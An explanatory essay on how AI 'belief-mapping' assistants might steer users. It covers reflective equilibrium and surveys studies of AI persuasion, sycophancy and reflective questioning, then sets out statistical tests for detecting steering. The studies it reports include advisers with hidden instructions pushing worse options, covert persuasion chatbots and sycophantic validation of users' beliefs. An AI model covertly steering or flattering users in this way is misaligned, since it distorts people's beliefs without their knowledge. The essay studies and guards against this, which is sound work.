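John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the end point reflective equilibrium. Someone might hold the principle that people should keep what they earn, but also judge that no child should go hungry because her parents are poor. If the principle rules out the taxes needed to feed the child, the person has to revise one or the other, and keeps revising until their principles and their judgments about cases agree. Norman Daniels later defended a wider version, in which the person also considers rival moral theories and background beliefs, such as those about human nature and how societies work.

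Seeking reflective equilibrium resembles a coherence shift, since in both cases the conclusion can change what someone thinks of the reasons. But a person seeking reflective equilibrium knows that she is giving something up and can say why. The student who became less bothered by a cubicle because of the local restaurants probably didn't realize she had changed her mind.

Critics object that people who start from different judgments can end in different equilibria. A libertarian and a socialist may each remove every conflict from their views and disagree as much as before. Even one person could end up with different views depending on which conflict she resolves first. The woman's three single-number repairs, which led to opposite forecasts, are a small example. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that coherence adds no credibility to beliefs that had none to begin with. A novel, for instance,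 can be coherent without being true. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that some people accept the gambler's fallacy both as a rule and in particular cases. They may believe, for example, that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. Their beliefs are consistent with each other but false, because earlier tosses don't change the chance of heads.

Defenders have several replies. Rawls wanted to start only from judgments a person makes with some confidence when she isn't upset or frightened and doesn't stand to gain from the answer. Daniels relied on the wider version of the method, in which a gambler also has to square his rule with what he knows about coins and statistics, and will find it much harder to keep. He also saw no way to settle in advance whether people who did all this would agree, because hardly anyone has done it thoroughly. T. M. Scanlon argued that the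 supposed alternatives either turn out to be the same method or start from assumptions that need the same kind of defence.

These replies work better for values than for forecasts. Two people might reach different equilibria on a question of value without either having made a mistake. But two opposite forecasts can't both prove accurate, however carefully the people who made them reflected, and the wider method helps with forecasts mainly by bringing in more evidence.

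Rawls's restriction on starting points also matters for an AI interview, because a judgment someone gives right after a slanted series of questions is a poor starting point, even if she feels calm and sure of it. If the assistant chooses which conflict she looks at first, it may also determine which equilibrium she reaches.

### Models of people and models of language

Claus Beisbart and two colleagues turned the method into a formal model in 2021. A person starts with some commitments, then adjusts a theory and her commitments in turn to raise a score:

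score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory fits her current commitments, systematicity measures how much it explains with few principles, and faithfulness measures how close she has stayed to her initial commitments. The weights a, s and f set how much each of these counts. If f is small, a neat theory can replace most of what she first believed. The model makes this trade-off visible, but someone still has to choose the weights, just as someone has to choose the repairs.

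Later models add chance or simulate groups to see when their members converge. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, observe that all of these models use very simple sets of beliefs, usually with no learning. Their own theory is about language models, which can sometimes become more accurate without anyone telling them the right answers, for example when copies of a model debate each other or when a model revises each of its answers in light of the others. Qiu and colleagues argue that such methods work by making the answers more coherent, meaning that each is easier to predict from the rest.

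They prove that favouring coherent answers raises the guaranteed minimum accuracy in bad cases, and that this guarantee is stronger when the model's initial expectations more closely match the world. In one test, a small model revised its answers to 100 school maths problems over 40 rounds. In the best setting, its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent. On problems not used in the revision, it rose from about 30 to 40 per cent.

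Coherence could also mislead the model. In early runs, its answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that these answers were coherent but often wrong. They got steadier results by tying half of the sampling to the model's starting point, which serves much the same purpose as the faithfulness term in the philosophers' score.

This is a serious result about language models, but it leaves the question open for people. The guarantee depends on good initial expectations, which a language model can get from an enormous amount of text. A user's other beliefs may be few, mistaken or partly the product of the same interview. Maths problems also have right answers that follow common rules, unlike many of the values on a belief map.

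Coherence in this sense is also relative to what is typical. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with sauces. Thirty per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and hardly anyone puts it on only one of them. Mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 35 per cent each, but only 17.5 per cent of people choose that pair, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer. Someone who likes mustard on her burger and mayonnaise on her fries would score close to zero. Her tastes don't contradict each other, and an assistant that made them more coherent would be replacing them with somebody else's.

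## How far conversations with AI move people's beliefs

An assistant can change a user's beliefs just by talking to her, even if it never proposes a repair. How far it changes them seems to depend on how it behaves. In open persuasion, the AI argues for a position and the user can see that it is arguing. In covert persuasion, it argues while appearing to do something else. A sycophantic AI agrees with the user whether or not she is right. Other chatbots only ask questions to help people reflect. The designer of a belief-mapping assistant would presumably want only the questions, but an assistant that defends its repairs at length is also persuading, and one that praises every answer is also being sycophantic.

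### Open persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models compete with people at changing minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The AI models shifted participants' ratings by about 13 points relative to that group.

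| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

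The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also rarely recognized when a persuader was wrong, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

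Someone who changes her mind because of a good argument hasn't been steered. But false claims aren't evidence, and in these conversations they were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The number of claims is harder to judge, because thirty-seven points in favour of a policy may mean that the case is strong, or only that the model was told to produce them.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. A stored belief map might slow this decline, as it might for coherence shifts.

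These models were instructed to persuade, which a belief-mapping assistant normally wouldn't be. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model told to argue for one side clearly shifted people's views, while the same model giving information had no detectable effect. The 13-point figure is therefore a better guide to what could happen if a company told its assistant to promote a view, and a poor forecast of what an ordinary mapping interview would do.

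Users can't rely on these conversations to move them toward the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

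People may also resist an AI less than they resist a person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a human, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it. A user who thinks this about a mapping assistant might also not challenge a doubtful statement.

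### Covert persuasion

In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

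Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because they can't make people sit through an argument they didn't ask for.

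This is reassuring about everyday chatbots, but less so about belief mapping. The total effect depends on how often the subject comes up as well as on how much each exchange moves people:

total effect ≈ number of exchanges on the subject × effect of each exchange

Someone who uses a chatbot mainly for recipes and spreadsheets may rarely mention economic policy, which would give even a persuasive chatbot little chance to influence her views on it. A belief-mapping assistant raises the subject itself and keeps asking about it. The 21-point figure doesn't apply to such an assistant either, because it came from a conversation in which the chatbot openly argued for one side. That conversation also took place at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect probably had little time to fade.

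Another experiment, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, found much larger effects when people went to an AI for advice on a particular decision. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants rated their options in everyday scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers raised preferences for the worse options by as much as 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and at most 20 points in the emotional ones. Even so, between 76 and 87 per cent of participants called them helpful.

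The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. One difference is that the participants in the field experiment already had a view of the policy, while few people have firm opinions about an imaginary fitness tracker. The woman estimating unemployment ten years from now is more like the people choosing a fitness tracker in this respect. She has also come to the assistant specifically to talk about future unemployment.

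### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to measure because it pushes different users in different directions. Suppose the woman and her brother disagree about what share of companies cut staff after adopting AI. She suspects four in five and he suspects two in five, and each gives their own figure a probability of 0.6 and the other's 0.4. Each asks a sycophantic assistant for five examples, and all ten it provides are real. Her list has four companies that cut staff and one that didn't, while his has two that did and three that didn't.

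If they treat the examples as fair samples, each should update by the usual rule:

new odds = old odds × P(examples | four in five) / P(examples | two in five)

Her examples are 5.3 times as likely if the true share is four in five as if it is two in five, so her credence in four in five rises from 0.6 to 0.89. His examples are about seven times as likely if the share is two in five, so his credence in four in five falls from 0.4 to 0.09. Their average credence moves only from 0.50 to 0.49, so a study that reported only the average would miss both changes. If the true share is three in five, both are now much more confident in a wrong figure. A fair sample, with three companies that cut staff, would have left them at 0.57 and 0.37.

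*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that even someone who updates her beliefs perfectly will become strongly committed to a belief on little evidence if the AI picks examples to fit her hypothesis. In the paper's experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Participants who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident from the first round to the third. Those who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule had to deal with examples they hadn't expected.

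Political opinions can shift in this way too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that talking to a chatbot instructed to validate people's views made those views 2.7 points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4 points. An ordinary chatbot didn't significantly increase extremity.

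*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a short chat with an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which very few experts had predicted. About 1,500 Americans faced decisions such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. After stating which way they were leaning, they chatted briefly with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with a more sycophantic one, or had no chat. The ordinary chatbot brought people closer together even though it was fairly sycophantic, with 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with no chat.

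| Chatbot | People leaning towards a higher answer | People leaning towards a lower answer | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

Here too, the average hides nearly all the movement in people's beliefs, but the movement is in the opposite direction from that in the example of the woman and her brother. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

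This is probably because the other 38 per cent of the considerations were useful. Someone who leans towards investing more has probably thought of the reasons to do so, but may not have thought of the reasons against. The ordinary chatbot also made answers more accurate on questions with a right answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the user, and the benefit disappeared.

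The two sets of results are more consistent than they first appear. In both, ordinary models didn't push people apart, and extra sycophancy moved people in the direction of their own views. How far sycophancy can move people is less certain. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI told to strengthen people's political views failed, and people's confidence fell instead, for up to 21 days.

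Both teams also found that which facts and arguments the AI presented mattered more than its tone. In Rathje's experiments, one-sided facts drove the increase in extremity, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did. Removing flattery such as "what a perceptive estimate" from an assistant's replies would therefore probably help less than stopping it from listing mostly reasons that fit the user's first answer.

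Results also depend on how researchers define sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some studies measure agreement with false statements, and others measure support for political views or for what people did in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), looks at quarrels and reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI ended up more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

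That study shows that the AI's behaviour changed people's judgments of the same kind of event, which is what matters for steering. Because it compared two kinds of AI, it can't show how either group would have judged the conflict without a chatbot.

An assistant that avoids sycophancy may lose some of its users' trust. In Rathje's experiments, people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A user could therefore dismiss a correct objection to her belief map as bias. But people seem to discount disagreement only partly, since the disagreeable chatbots still made their views less extreme, by about 2.3 points. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, however, found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

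### Questions that help people reflect

Chip is the chatbot that comes closest to a belief-mapping assistant. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) had it talk to people who believed a conspiracy theory. In street epistemology, one person asks another how they came to a belief and how well they can support it. People who talked to Chip held their belief less strongly afterwards, but so did people who reflected on their beliefs without a chatbot, which suggests that the reflection mattered more than the AI.

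In one transcript that Meyer and colleagues published, a man called Francis believes that someone murdered the financier Jeffrey Epstein to protect a criminal network. Chip asks whether he wants to rephrase the belief, what he means by it, whether it is important to him and how he came to hold it. It then asks about his doubts, how he would respond to evidence for the official account, and whether he is assuming anything that the evidence doesn't support. Francis says that "there is always a chance" but that nobody will ever know the truth. Finally, Chip summarises the conversation and asks whether he is satisfied.

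Chip never argues that Francis is wrong, but its questions aren't neutral. Meyer and colleagues instructed it to "gently guide" people to see possible contradictions and to note beliefs that might be poorly justified. Chip asks Francis what might count against his belief, but not what might count against the official account. Anyone who answers such questions honestly will probably think of a few doubts, even about something true.

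That may be fine for conspiracy theories, where the researchers had good reason to think most participants were too confident. But it would be a problem for a belief map, because the assistant can't assume every user is overconfident about everything. A fairer test would be to ask people with well-supported beliefs the same questions. If they lost as much confidence as the conspiracy theorists, the questions would be lowering confidence in general without helping people tell good beliefs from bad ones.

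Another transcript shows that a summary can lose a participant's correction. The participant had endorsed the claim that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps natural cures from the public under pressure from drug companies. Midway through the conversation, the participant says that it is "more of government than FDA". Chip acknowledges this, but its final summary again attributes the suppression to the FDA, and the participant replies "Satisfied".

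### What happens in ordinary use

Experiments show how far a conversation can move someone's beliefs, but not how often that happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models classified the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors work elsewhere.

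The study's term for the harm is situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm:

- **Reality distortion potential** is moderate if the AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information, and severe if it confirms delusions or makes things up.
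- **Value judgment distortion potential** is moderate if the user regularly relies on the AI to decide what is right or wrong, and severe if she hands over her moral judgment systematically.
- **Action distortion potential** covers users who leave decisions that involve their values to the AI, such as what to write to a partner.

Among the severe kinds, reality distortion potential was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent. The researchers found no clear cases of someone adopting a value judgment that wasn't her own, but they could have found one only if the user had said so in the same conversation.

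The overall rates are low partly because people use Claude so much for programming, where moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in under 1 per cent of conversations. The figure was about 5 per cent for society and culture and 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, which are closer than programming to conversations about someone's worldview. Distortion usually came from Claude agreeing too readily with a belief, and outright fabrication was rare.

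Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards more personal subjects explains only part of the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. New models, more openness from users or a change in who gives feedback could each have contributed, but their effects can't be separated using this data.

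Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average. This was also true when someone had apparently adopted a false belief, but not when people had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. The ratings can't show whether the same users would have preferred a more careful answer. They suggest that a company can't rely on complaints to learn whether its assistant is distorting people's beliefs, since the people affected tend to be pleased.

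These categories only partly overlap with steering. A user can become less accurate without being steered, by drawing a false conclusion from honest but incomplete evidence. A slider can also steer a user towards the truth. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what these users would have believed without Claude.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to have an AI map their beliefs and then measured how their conclusions changed. Chip clarified beliefs and read back a summary, but it drew no links, asked for no probabilities and proposed no repairs. The persuasion experiments measured changes in opinion carefully, but mostly with an AI that was arguing for something. We can't use either the 13-point shift from open argument or the near-zero effect of a model that only informs to estimate how far a mapping assistant would move its users. A map adds thresholds, categories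 and repairs to the conversation, and these can change someone's answers even if the assistant never argues for anything.

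## How to detect steering

A developer could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning users to two versions of the assistant that differ only in a feature that gives users no evidence or argument. Question order is a convenient choice. One version would ask about lost jobs before new jobs, and the other would reverse the order. Both would end by asking how likely unemployment is to exceed 15 per cent, and the developer would compare the two groups' final credences.

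Changing the order is easy. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers that talk to people aloud, notes that these interviewers can shuffle both the questions and the answer choices. Keeping everything else the same is harder, because an assistant that words its own follow-ups might mention a closed factory in only one version. Users might then answer differently because they learned different facts. The developer can prevent this by writing all the facts in advance, or can at least check the transcripts for any that were added.

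### How many users the test needs

The estimated effect is a subtraction:

effect = average final credence in version 1 − average final credence in version 2

Random assignment leaves chance as the main rival explanation for a gap. The standard error measures how large a gap chance tends to produce. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the answers in the two versions, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of users, then

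standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Researchers usually want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone would produce only 5 per cent of the time. They also usually want 80 per cent power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. That adds another 0.84 standard errors. To detect an effect of d points when answers have a standard deviation of s, each version therefore needs

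n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Detecting a 5-point shift on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 requires 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25 = 392 people per version. A 10-point shift would require 98, and a 2-point shift would require 2,450.

Also asking for a credence at the start can reduce these numbers, because the developer can then account for differences that existed before the interview. If starting and final credences correlate at 0.8, the 392 falls to about 141. But users may stick to the number they gave first, which would hide some of the steering.

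If a developer tests each statement in a map of 200 separately at the 5 per cent level, about ten will appear to show steering even if there is none. Choosing a few important statements beforehand, or requiring a larger gap, reduces the risk of these false alarms.

People who leave early can also spoil the comparison. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 1,039 Germans to interviews about migration by voice, by text or in whichever form they preferred, but could analyse only 571. They couldn't match the interview and survey records of about a quarter, who had to type in an identification number. Others gave up, especially those assigned to voice. If a slanted version of a belief-mapping tool irritated sceptics into quitting, it would seem to have persuaded the users who remained.

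### Changes that an average hides

Averages can hide the effect of a sycophantic assistant. Suppose half the users start at 35 and half at 65, and one version of the assistant pushes them to 25 and 75. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation has grown from 15 to 25. The developer should therefore compare the spread of answers as well as the average. This takes more people, roughly 860 per version to detect a 10 per cent increase in the standard deviation.

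Comparing the spread can also miss a change. If the users at 35 and 65 swapped places, they would all cross the midpoint, but the average and the spread would stay the same. The developer can find such changes by comparing users who started with similar views. If a version raises the credences of people who started high by 5 points and lowers those of people who started low by 5, the gap between the two groups widens by 10 points, and 392 people per version are again enough to detect it.

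Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) made several of these comparisons in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a chat with one of six popular AI models. Three quarters of the participants, chosen at random, discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

On American politics, participants in the discussions changed their answers by an average of 0.94 points in either direction. Random variation alone could produce a change that large. If people's answers varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, two answers from the same person would differ by about 1.1 points on average, even if nobody had changed their mind. The discussions therefore need to be compared with the travel chats, and they shifted views significantly more.

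The spread of opinion grew by 0.10 to 0.11 points after the discussions. Without the travel group for comparison, the study would probably have reported that AI pushed people's opinions further apart, since chance was unlikely to explain the increase. But the difference from the travel group fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the evidence is only suggestive.

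### Why one user is hard to test

The woman may care more about whether the assistant steered her than about averages. Suppose her answers to the same question vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two answers has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, so a change has to exceed 1.96 × 14.1, or about 28 points, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If she gives high unemployment a probability of 0.3 in spring and 0.5 in autumn, that 20-point difference may be day-to-day variation, not a change of mind.

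More answers would help in principle, but to detect a 5-point effect with 80 per cent power, the user would have to answer about 63 times under each version, and she would soon remember her earlier answers. A developer can usually tell her how a feature affects people like her, but not how it affected her.

### Estimating the belief behind an answer

One person's answers reveal more if she answers related questions with different categories. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, developed a model for this. It extends the compromise between a person's belief and an even spread over the categories by adding two influences from earlier answers:

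stated probability = w₁ × belief + w₂ × even share + w₃ × last answer + w₄ × implied answer + error

The four weights add up to 1. The third term accounts for people's tendency to give a number close to their previous one. The fourth covers answers worked out from earlier ones. Someone who has assigned a probability of 0.3 to unemployment above 15 per cent may subtract to get 0.7 for a rate below that, without thinking about unemployment again. The two answers will be coherent, but any bias in the 0.3 will carry over to the 0.7.

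A simplified example shows how the weights can be worked out. Ignore earlier answers and random error for now, and suppose the woman gives 0.275 to a rate above 15 per cent when the assistant offers two categories, and 0.2125 when it offers four, one of which is above 15. The even share has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, and her answer has fallen by 0.0625. The weight on the even share must therefore be 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.25, and her underlying belief is

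(0.275 − 0.25 × 0.5) / 0.75 = 0.2

Now suppose her second answer is also pulled halfway towards her first, so she says 0.244 instead. The same calculation would put the weight on the even share at only about 0.125 and her belief at 0.24. Her effort to be consistent has hidden half the bias, so the model has to estimate both influences together.

Random error is a more serious obstacle. If each answer varies by 0.1, a gap of 0.06 between two answers provides almost no evidence. Prava's team therefore used a series of questions with different categories and looked for the beliefs and weights that best reproduced all the answers. They used weighted least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual answers and lets some answers count more than others.

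The team applied the model to two data sets. The answers came from students and from a broader group of web survey respondents, according to the project report on Grantome, a website that lists research grants. Both biases appeared for most questions and most people. Prava and colleagues also found that the amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same screen. Better arrangements reduced the biases but didn't remove them.

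Other models have the same purpose. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* earlier combined a person's own support for an event with a pull towards equal probabilities. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) introduces a newer way to recover the hidden probability and applies it to data from an earlier experiment.

None of these models can remove an influence that its equation leaves out. If the woman took the figure of 15 per cent as a hint that such a rate was realistic, the model would count the hint's effect as part of her belief. If she had no view before the interview, the questions may have helped her form the "belief" that the model recovers.

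### Why a stable map can still be slanted

Repeating the whole interview shows whether a person gets a similar map each time. In the two-wave study of meat-eating, the maps people made with the *Visual Network tool* had satisfactory reliability in both content and structure. *Assessing complex belief structures with the triads task* tested another method, which builds belief networks from scores of how similar ideas are to each other. Among 56 people, scores from two sessions two weeks apart had an average correlation of 0.78.

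These are useful results, because a map that changed completely in two weeks would be of little use to anyone. But a tool can slant a map in the same way both times. In a simple model, where variance is the square of the standard deviation,

retest correlation = variance of beliefs / (variance of beliefs + variance of random error)

If people's beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the random error in each interview has a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between two interviews is 400 / 500, or 0.80. It stays at 0.80 if the assistant adds 10 points to everyone's answer in both interviews. If the assistant pushes different users in different directions, but each user the same way every time, the maps look more reliable. When those pushes have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated to what people believed, the correlation rises to 500 / 600, or 0.83.

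If an AI interview shifted people's beliefs the same way each time, maps from two interviews would agree with each other but misstate what people had thought beforehand. This could happen in interviews about eating meat. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, 101 people reported weaker commitment to eating meat after a brief conversation with ChatGPT-4o than before it. Their beliefs that eating meat was necessary and natural also weakened, but their beliefs that it was normal and nice did not. The study had no comparison group, so answering twice may explain part of the change.

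### Checking interviews against other measures

In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) asked sociology PhD students to grade transcripts of AI and human interviews on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with what a human expert could have achieved in an online text chat. The graders weren't told whether an AI or a human had conducted each interview.

| Interview | Average grade |
|---|---|
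| AI, by voice | 3.9 |
| Human, face to face | 3.6 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 |

There were only 15 to 17 interviews of each kind, so the ranking is uncertain. The AI was instructed never to suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme", and a trained reader could probably catch it breaking that rule. But that reader could hardly tell from one transcript that asking two harmless questions in the opposite order would have led to a different forecast.

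A survey may offer a more direct check for steering, depending on whether people take it before or after the AI interview. Wuttke's participants did the interview, which was about migration, and then answered standard survey questions on the same subject. That order suited the study, which was mainly about what conversations add to surveys. It wouldn't work as a test for steering, because an interview that changed people's views would change their survey answers too, and the two would still agree. A developer should randomize which comes first.

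Interviews can also be checked against later behaviour, which is further removed from the interview itself. Geiecke and Jaravel report that in Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland's study of why people avoid the stock market, the content of AI interviews helped predict people's choices in a survey eight months later. So the interviews captured something that lasted, but a view planted by the interviewer could also last and affect later choices.

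Predictions about particular decisions have been less successful. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten main questions and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide something between oneself and others, and GPT-5 tried to predict each person's responses.

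| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| The main questions only | 39.5% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

An hour of conversation made no measurable difference. With so few people, the study could have missed a small benefit, but the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Follow-ups tailored to the person did no better than four fixed ones.

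The interviews contained some information about personality. The model made two guesses at which of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types each person had. One of the guesses was right for 54 per cent of people with the follow-ups, up from 33 per cent without them. Predictions of five broader personality traits hardly improved, so this finding is less secure.

Su and colleagues used another AI model to investigate why 453 predictions were wrong. For 85 per cent of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. People had described their values and fears in general terms, which seldom showed what they would do when two values conflicted.

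A belief map could have the same gap. It may record that the woman values both honesty and loyalty without showing whether she would report a friend who cheated. If the assistant fills in that answer from her general values, it is guessing. Comparing the map's predictions with her choices and with the majority's choices would expose such guesses. The comparison wouldn't show whether the assistant had steered her, because a map can also predict badly by leaving things out.

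### Changing the elicitor or asking later

A developer can also replace the whole assistant or follow up with users later. These comparisons cover more than one feature, but their results are harder to interpret.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI model | One model's peculiar influence | Assumptions both models share |
| A human elicitor | Effects peculiar to AI | Habits that people and AI share |
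| No assistant | The assistant's total effect | How much of it was learning |
| Asking later with the map hidden | Answers that depended on seeing the map | Steering that has lasted |

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference between the six models in how they changed people's views. This is reassuring about the risk that one company's model has an unusual slant, but all six could have the same slant.

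When two models produce different maps, the reason may simply be that they conduct interviews differently. Before their main study, Wuttke and colleagues tried switching their interviewer from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-5 lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they went back to GPT-4o. A company that updates its model should therefore repeat its tests for steering, even if it keeps the same instructions.

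Studies comparing AI with human interviewers tend to be small because human interviewers are expensive. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (*Can AI interview?*, 2026) randomly assigned students to a text interview with a person or a small AI model, and analysed 41 interviews. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65 per cent more text. The answers were about equally specific, but the study was too small to rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

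Guven and colleagues measured the quality of the interviews, not changes in belief. If they had compared final credences with a standard deviation of 25 points, about 20 people in each group could have detected only a shift of 22 points or more. A human elicitor isn't a neutral standard either, because people also ask questions in some order and react to the answers.

The broadest comparison is with users who have no assistant. They could write their credences and reasons in empty boxes, with the same facts and the same time to think. Equal time matters because reflection can change people's minds without a chatbot, as it did for the conspiracy theorists in the study of Chip. Any remaining difference between the two groups may not all be steering, since the assistant may also have helped its users understand the facts.

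Asking again after a month works best if the developer randomizes that step too, showing half the users their map before they answer. Suppose the average credence is 0.6 among users who see the map and 0.4 among those who don't. Seeing the map then accounts for the gap of 0.2, although some of this may be because the map reminded users of good reasons. Users who don't see the map may have drifted back because the steering wore off, or because they forgot what they had learned. Asking which facts they remember would help to distinguish these explanations.

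### Tracing a conclusion to its source

An investigator can use provenance records to examine a single map. She starts from a conclusion, follows the links back to the statements that support it, and notes who supplied each statement, who changed it, and which question came just before it. She can then remove the assistant's contributions and recalculate the conclusion.

In the earlier example, the assistant entered the woman's reason twice. Removing the duplicate would lower her credence in high unemployment from 0.79 to 0.56.

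Software for hand-drawn maps already keeps some records of this kind. *Cognitive-affective maps extended logic* (Fenn, Gouret and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of programs for maps on which people mark how they feel about each idea. One program logs every step researchers take in analysing the maps. A belief-mapping assistant would need to start logging earlier, during the interview.

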